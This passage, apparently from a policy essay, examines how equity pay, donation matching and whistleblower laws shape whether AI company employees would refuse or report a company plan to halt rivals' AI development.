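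Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken". It also quoted OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

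In July 2026, staff from both companies signed a joint appeal for the United States to control the pace of AI development, according to a headline listed in 李's *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO").

These cases show that some employees speak out despite holding shares, but not how many stay quiet because of them, since a decision to keep quiet leaves no record. Resignation is also a weak check on a company's leaders, because colleagues can take over the work. If the people most likely to refuse an order have already left, leaders will face less resistance to the next one.

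Many Anthropic employees have promised to give away part of their shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reported that about half take part in a programme under which the company matches the equity they pledge. The matching cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, according to its registration document, which Token Runner quotes. This is evidence of generosity, but while the founders' pledges only redirect a gain, matching increases it for anyone who values the charities as much as their own bank account. Suppose the employee with $5 million pledges a quarter of it and the company matches the pledge one for one. The employee's own gain from a halt falls from $15 million to $11.25 million, but the chosen charities gain $7.5 million, so together they gain $18.75 million.

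Wealth might also make people braver. An employee with $10 million can resign without worrying about money, and the OpenAI staff who sold shares in 2025 are in that position. Most of Anthropic's staff are still waiting for their lock-ups to end, and recent recruits may have nothing vested. Nobody seems to have tested whether richer employees object more often. Kokotajlo objected despite risking most of what he had, so wealth isn't necessary, though it would presumably help.

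### Protecting people who refuse or report

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to punish risk-related criticism by withholding vested financial benefits. A company could go further and let unvested shares keep vesting for anyone it dismissed for refusing to help with a halt or for reporting one.

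Suppose $3 million of the employee's $5 million has vested, and the company dismisses anyone who refuses or reports. The share price quadruples if the halt succeeds and stays the same if the plan fails.

| What happens | Shares kept under ordinary vesting | Shares kept under protected vesting |
|---|---|---|
| The employee helps and the halt succeeds | $20 million | $20 million |
| The employee refuses, but the halt succeeds anyway | $12 million | $20 million |
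| The employee reports the plan and someone stops it | $3 million | $5 million |

Protected vesting removes the whole penalty for a refusal that changes nothing, but an employee whose report stops the halt is still $15 million worse off than one who helped the halt succeed. This protection is worth having, but it can't make staff disinterested. The company would also need an outsider to judge claims, so that people who were leaving anyway couldn't invent an objection to keep their shares.

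AI companies could pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, so that the people who test models, write risk reports and control access to the strongest systems would not gain from a rising share price. To match OpenAI's average stock pay, a company with 200 such employees would need about $300 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spent on matching donations in 2025. But salaried staff might still favour their employer, as the fixed-fee agents favoured their clients.

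People paid in cash can also fear losing their jobs. Rajgopal, who co-wrote the options study, blamed that fear for the silence at Wells Fargo, where 5,300 employees were involved in a scandal over fake accounts (AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016)). A few employees did speak up, although he said no one had, and some of them said the bank fired them for it.

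American law protects some objectors. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids it to retaliate against staff who report suspected fraud on shareholders. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who give the Securities and Exchange Commission new evidence of violations can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. But these laws are about misleading investors, so a company that told its shareholders about a dangerous plan might not be breaking them.

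California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they have good reason to believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report the danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

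The Act has gaps that matter for a pivotal act. It doesn't protect engineers without safety duties, and it counts a cyberattack by an AI model only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack supervised by executives might not be covered. An older section of California's labour code does protect any employee who refuses to take part in a crime. That would cover an engineer told to break into a rival's computers, but not one told to work on a lawful plan to shut the rival down.

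The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to AI workers across the country. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so its supporters may have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

Courts can order a company to give an employee their job back or pay for lost shares, but usually only after months or years. Legal protection is therefore most useful while a halt is still being planned, when an employee can report the plan to someone able to stop it.
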